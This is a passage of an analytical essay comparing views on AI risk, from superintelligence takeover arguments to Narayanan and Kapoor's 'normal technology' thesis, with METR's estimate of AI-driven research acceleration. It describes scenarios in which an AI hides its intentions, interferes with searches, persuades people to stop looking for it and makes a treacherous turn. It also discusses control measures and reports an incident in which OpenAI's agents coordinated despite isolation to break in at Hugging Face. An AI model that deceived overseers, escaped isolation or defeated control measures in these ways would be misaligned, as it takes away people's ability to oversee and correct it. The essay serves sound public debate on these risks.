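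Against a superintelligence, humans would be in the position of the native seaweeds. The invasive weed did nothing when the divers arrived, because it could not know what they were doing. A superintelligence could have read the history of the eradication campaign, and it would have the advantage in foresight and organisation. It could spread to many places before anyone noticed, interfere with the search and persuade some of the people looking for it to stop.

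The comparison assumes the AI is better at both, but the sepsis teams show that today's agents can organise badly. It also leaves out that people, unlike seaweeds, can act before the invader arrives. The Mediterranean invasion was first seen beside an aquarium, and keeping the weed in its tank would have been far easier than clearing it from the sea.

### Three replies

The first reply is that AI depends on people. It runs on chips that only a few factories can make, in data centres that need electricity, cooling and repairs. People could shut it down if they knew that they should and agreed to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would hide its intentions for as long as it needed human workers, and would use that time to replace them. People disagree about whether intelligence brings that much power. AI's dependence on people does limit it today, but that limit will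 weaken as machines take over more of the work of building and maintaining machines, and as people come to rely on AI and have more to lose by switching it off.

A second reply is that many AIs, and the people defending against them, would keep one another in check, much as Brown and Duguid thought rival laboratories did. Yet mutual review was unreliable in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, where all the agents ran on the same model, and the agents at Hugging Face cooperated when they were supposed to be isolated. Competing systems from different companies might do better. But a balance of power among AIs might not protect humans, who might have little to bargain with.

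Both replies are stronger if AI improves slowly, and so is Brown and Duguid's first premise, that forecasters skip difficult steps. Bostrom describes the speed of improvement as the effort that goes into improving a system divided by the difficulty of improving it further. In recursive self-improvement, AI speeds up the making of better AI, which speeds it up further, so the effort grows with the system's own ability. Bostrom accepts that political institutions would have good opportunities to adapt if the process took decades, so his disagreement with the social-shaping view is largely about how long it would take.

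The technologist Ramez Naam thinks there will be time. He agrees that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, because each advance is harder to find than the last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies another limit, which is how long each cycle of feedback takes. Suppose the first generation of AI needs a year to produce the next, and each later generation needs half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations would then fit into two years, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. But if training and testing always take at least a month, no more than twelve generations fit into a year, so progress could still be extremely fast but not infinite.

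Less than six weeks after Naam's essay, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Over 11 weeks, its staff examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed some 80% of the acceleration to AI, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. They found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent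 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR's estimate counts against one of Naam's reasons for doubt, the lack of visible acceleration, but it does not settle whether the process can sustain itself. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the doubling is more alarming than it sounds. Progress depends on computing power as well as researchers, so she calculates that AI must be making researchers about ten times as productive to double it. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her calculation also supports Naam, because a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity only doubles progress.

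Institutions could be too slow even if Naam is right. If progress became twice as fast, a law that took two years to negotiate would come into force after what used to be four years of progress. Warning systems can lag too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

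### Acting before the danger exists

Yudkowsky and Soares still see a use for institutions. They want an international treaty to stop the development of more capable AI. Governments would gather the most advanced chips in places that inspectors could monitor, and nobody could keep more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 anywhere else. The treaty would make it illegal to publish research on more efficient AI methods. Its members would enforce it against countries that refused to join, if necessary by destroying a data centre. Yudkowsky and Soares take some hope from the fact that governments have so far avoided a nuclear war that many people once expected, and they mean their book to help prevent the disaster it predicts.

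In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys civilisation by default. Since nobody can put a ball back, he argues that a world with a black ball in its urn would need much stronger global governance and policing able to stop almost any individual in time. In one version, everyone would wear a device that records them continuously. He does not recommend this outright, and recognises that such powers could serve a tyranny. Brown and Duguid's fear that an exaggerated threat would make civil liberties look like a luxury applies even more to this proposal than to Joy's.

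Both sides therefore depend on institutions, but they differ over when those institutions must act. Brown and Duguid's historical examples mostly show societies responding after the harm began, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky think the response to superintelligence must come before it. There are a few precedents for acting early, such as the 1995 agreement between governments to ban laser weapons designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. But armies gave up little by agreeing, while AI companies and their governments would give up something they consider enormously valuable. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that these tools do not yet exist and that competition discourages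 any company or country from slowing down alone.

Bostrom's latest position on delay is less cautious than his earlier work might suggest. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone now alive will eventually die and it might cure ageing. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without it and would have 1,400 with it. Building it would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42. This calculation leaves out future generations, whose loss makes extinction so much worse than other disasters in his earlier writing. When he allows for progress in safety research, the best course in many of his models is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He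 also warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. A pause at that stage would come when the rewards for continuing were greatest and when a system capable of a treacherous turn would have the most reason to appear safe.

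## What Narayanan and Kapoor keep and change

Bostrom and Yudkowsky want people to act before superintelligence exists. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic measures against it would be a mistake because those measures would worsen AI's more ordinary dangers. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the essay in April 2025. It has a lot in common with Brown and Duguid's reply to Joy, but Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about machines that could already hold a conversation and write software.

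Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal technology" to describe today's AI as a tool, to predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and to prescribe that people treat it as one. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They call this the median outcome and do not attach probabilities to it or to the alternatives. They also decline to predict what might follow, which would be like trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

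### From invention to adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's progress into invention, innovation and adoption. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns a method into a product, such as a code editor that writes part of the program. Adoption begins when individuals learn to use the product and continues as organisations, laws and habits adapt to it.

A good result at one stage shows little about the next. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, but as Narayanan points out in slides for a World Bank conference, lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. He would judge methods by benchmarks, products by experiments that measure how much they help people, early adoption by surveys, and later adaptation by economic statistics.

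Each stage is slowed by different things. Invention slows when researchers crowd around popular ideas. AI researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for decades, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the field has now settled too firmly on the current design. Innovation is slow where mistakes have serious consequences, because developers must learn from real use in small steps. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar feedback loop, but it took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly companies could expand their tests.

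Safety concerns also slow adoption. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in internal tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The deepest changes take the longest. Factories took about forty years to become much more productive with electricity because their owners had to redesign them around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a fuller version of Brown and Duguid's complaint about counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million". They name the missing steps and explain why each takes time, which also makes their view less dependent on the latest model. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that people should not adopt their view because of a disappointing release or abandon it because of a breakthrough.

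### Power and intelligence

People who expect superintelligence often rank animals, humans and machines on a single scale of intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can define or measure such a scale, and that what matters is power, the ability to modify one's environment. Humans are far more powerful than their distant ancestors because they have better tools and more knowledge, not better brains. AI is another tool, so it adds to the power of the people who use it. On this view, an AI system, however intelligent, has no power over an electricity grid until somebody connects it to the grid.

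Narayanan and Kapoor make a testable prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests, especially if the humans work in teams with simple software. Fast calculation gives a computer a decisive advantage in chess, but much of the error in a political forecast comes from chance, and they think good forecasters are already close to the lowest error possible.

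Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI rapidly improves itself, sees no reason why forecasting ability should stop at the human level. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, he points out that someone writing in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Researchers have since found amateurs who forecast better, and better ways to combine many people's forecasts.

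Narayanan and Kapoor reply that biology does not fix human ability, which grows with people's tools, including AI. This is consistent, but it makes their position too easy to defend. If every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in humans using AI, then AI can never surpass them. The question of control depends on whether the human still contributes anything. A person working with a chess program could once beat the program alone, but today's programs play just as well without the person's help.

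### Control without alignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Yudkowsky's case depends on this being hard, but Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without solving alignment. Auditors can test a system before and during its use. Monitoring can alert people when it behaves unexpectedly, and automatic cut-offs can stop it. Under the principle of "least privilege", operators give the system access only to what its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor put less trust in having a person approve every action, because that person either slows the work down or approves actions without properly checking them.

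Narayanan and Kapoor also want most defences against misuse to be placed outside the model. A model that drafts an email cannot reliably detect whether the user plans to use it for fraud. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the message.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor go further and write that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Alexander agrees that control methods are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but expects them to fail against much more capable AI, as ordinary computer security fails against a determined spy agency. Besides using good passwords, spy agencies try to make sure that their own employees are not working for the enemy, which is the counterpart of alignment.

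The break-in at Hugging Face counts against the claim that control is easy. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, but they coordinated anyway. Better isolation might have stopped them, but one of the world's most experienced AI companies failed to achieve it.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to nonproliferation, which means restricting who may have powerful AI. Resilience is a society's capacity to absorb, limit and recover from harm, whatever its source. They want governments to protect democratic institutions and build the technical and administrative skills that good defences need. They also favour some measures that would help however AI develops, and others that make sense only if AI stays under human control.

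They defended this approach in May 2026 against the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson accepted their account of AI's slow effect on jobs but thought AI's dangers might justify extraordinary regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an intervention is more extraordinary the more it anticipates harms nobody has demonstrated, burdens companies instead of the people who misuse their products, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The American government did at least the last two when it forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

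Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nuclear nonproliferation was costly, but that governments could partly enforce it because a bomb requires enriched uranium. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. Rivals can match the leading models within months, so governments would need ever more control over what people may publish, and a single technical advance could still defeat the policy. They prefer the way society dealt with the early internet's worms, programs that spread from computer to computer. Companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and issued repairs faster. Governments could guard against engineered diseases by screening orders for synthetic genetic material and tracking dangerous supplies, which would also stop attackers who had never used AI.

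The claim about bottlenecks is open to dispute, because training the most capable models takes large numbers of advanced chips. Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed treaty relies on that bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan regard export controls on chips as a modest measure that causes a delay of a few months at most. They accept that a delay can help defenders prepare, so part of the disagreement is about how long a delay is possible.

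Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that slow diffusion offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They also concede that the American government is bad at what resilience requires, such as passing laws, funding defences for schools and hospitals, and getting its agencies to cooperate.

### The five premises compared

| Brown and Duguid's premise | What Narayanan and Kapoor do with it |
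|---|---|
| Forecasts made from technology alone skip steps | Keep it, and name what slows each step |
| Technology and society co-evolve | Keep it, and add that slow adoption also slows innovation |
| Replication depends on an environment that people can alter | Broaden it: many limits on AI lie outside the system, where a better design cannot remove them |
| Machines lack the learning and social life of a rival | Drop it, and rely on human control of much more capable machines |
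| Warnings provoke action that defeats them | Rely on it less, and prefer defences that work without an accurate forecast |

As the fourth row shows, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become far more advanced than it is now, so better machines alone would not refute their argument. But this expectation also makes their argument depend much more on control, because they cannot rely on the machines being inept if control fails.

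Both pairs of authors use nuclear power as an example of society slowing a technology. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is a better comparison for AI accidents than nuclear weapons, because reactors did not set off an arms race and people living near them had reason to object. But rising costs also slowed reactor building, and AI may not face that pressure.

Brown and Duguid asked for "radically new institutions", while Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to get better at normal policymaking. These remedies are closer than they look, because Narayanan and Kapoor say the American government would need considerable reform before it could do that.

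A prediction about the median outcome also doesn't rule out disaster. Carlsmith's estimates implied about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe. Someone could accept that figure and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the median, because the catastrophe would not happen in the other 95% of cases. An unlikely catastrophe can still justify precautions, just as homeowners buy fire insurance even though most houses never burn down.

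Narayanan and Kapoor reject such estimates because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could help settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements resolved the doubt. Alexander replies that a COVID-19 pandemic also looked speculative in early 2020, when waiting for certainty was the wrong policy. Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to prioritize reducing uncertainty. But unlike the asteroid, AI keeps changing while researchers study the risk, because companies keep building more capable systems.

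### AI as a social technology

*AI as Social Technology* (2026), by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, compares AI with markets and bureaucracies instead of electricity. They argue that all three let large numbers of people coordinate by reducing a complicated society to a summary, such as a price, a census category or a language model's statistical picture of its training text. Every summary leaves something out, which can shift power from one group to another. In nineteenth-century Chicago, standard grades let merchants buy grain without inspecting it. Grain elevator owners then mixed good grain with bad until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade, at the farmers' expense. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly ask how fast AI will spread and how people can control it, while Farrell and Shalizi ask whom it will empower. Farrell and Shalizi's view complicates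 Brown and Duguid's, because a government that runs on AI would be using the technology it is trying to restrain. They consider it a category error to see language models as agents in the making, a position that is harder to maintain after the Hugging Face break-in.

### Gradual change and loss of control

People can still lose control of a gradual change. The seaweed *Caulerpa* took years to spread through the Mediterranean, and nobody stopped it. People could lose control of AI in a similar way, by handing over one decision after another, each for a good reason, until taking them back became too difficult.

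*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios of this kind leave out the people who would resist. People who lose jobs or autonomy to AI could organise against the companies and groups that benefit from it. Today's protests are too small to stop AI's diffusion, but they could grow if they joined with other grievances, such as surveillance. This applies Brown and Duguid's idea of co-evolution to AI, but a movement against job losses would not necessarily make AI easier to control.

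Narayanan and Kapoor answer the worry about control by arguing that a long chain of causes connects a more capable model to its effects on society, so people can intervene at many points. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. That fits most harms at work or in public services, but not the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while OpenAI was still evaluating its agents.

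Alexander thinks recursive self-improvement would overwhelm these safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI cannot remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. In a footnote, however, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

The philosopher Dan Williams, who sympathises with the sceptics, raises a different problem in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He argues that their best arguments concern speed and scale. These arguments may show that AI will improve itself more slowly, that superintelligence will be less powerful, or that society will change more gradually than many people fear, but they don't show that AI is going in a different direction. Sceptics also have to admit that they could be wrong about the speed, and Williams thinks this uncertainty should weigh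 heavily in collective decisions.

Someone who correctly predicts how a technology will develop can still be wrong about how it will affect people. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, described how AI might develop up to 2026. Williams counts this forecast as a success for those who expect superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that its technical predictions were "eerily accurate", but say that its predictions about society were mostly in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo conceded.

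That answer does not resolve Williams's objection. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an October interview with Narayanan, introduces his view as the idea that AI resembles past revolutionary technologies closely enough for people to have a road map. Such a map is useful for the coming decades. But if AI is slowly approaching superintelligence, institutions will have more time to prepare but will still have to face it, and Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately end their forecast before that point.

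### How fast AI is spreading

People who expected fast progress in AI's capabilities have forecast better than many of their critics. Williams recounts that in a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI won gold in July 2025. Progress has also sped up. Williams reports a measure of how long skilled people take to do the software tasks that leading systems complete half the time. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three or four months since 2024.

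Those results concern invention, so Narayanan and Kapoor can accept them. The AI industry's growth is harder for them to set aside, because customers pay for products. Williams calls AI perhaps the fastest-growing industry in human history, though a few kinds of customer could account for much of the demand.

User numbers are easy to misread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that people who expect rapid diffusion point to ChatGPT, which gained 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that curious people will try a free product long before they reorganise their work around it. A year after that early growth, ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

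Surveys of doctors' chatbot use give very different results depending on the question. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of respondents used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite one in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, according to a study that Narayanan cites. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. This is equivalent to a 25% gain during the hours of use, but those hours were so few that the economy as a whole gained little.

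Those figures are more than two years old, and they don't show the large differences between professions. In a survey of programmers that Alexander cites, 62% used AI to help write code. But faster work by individuals doesn't necessarily speed up a whole organisation. Narayanan and Kapoor find that the parts of a job AI takes over are seldom the bottleneck, because earlier technologies had already made them faster. The bottlenecks often come from regulation or other outside constraints. In science, for example, AI could make hypotheses quick to produce and leave testing as the slow step.

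The American economy as a whole still looked normal in May 2026. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of Thompson's evidence, economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. But such figures could miss an early effect. If companies responded to AI by hiring fewer people instead of laying off staff, the change could grow for some time without much public alarm.

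Economy-wide averages of AI adoption may be the wrong measure for judging the risk of catastrophe. Alexander argues that the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and can use their newest models immediately. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic, one of these companies, had roughly doubled. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI does not slow them down. Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits are strongest in medicine and law, where regulators and liability already make people careful, and weakest in the companies that build AI.
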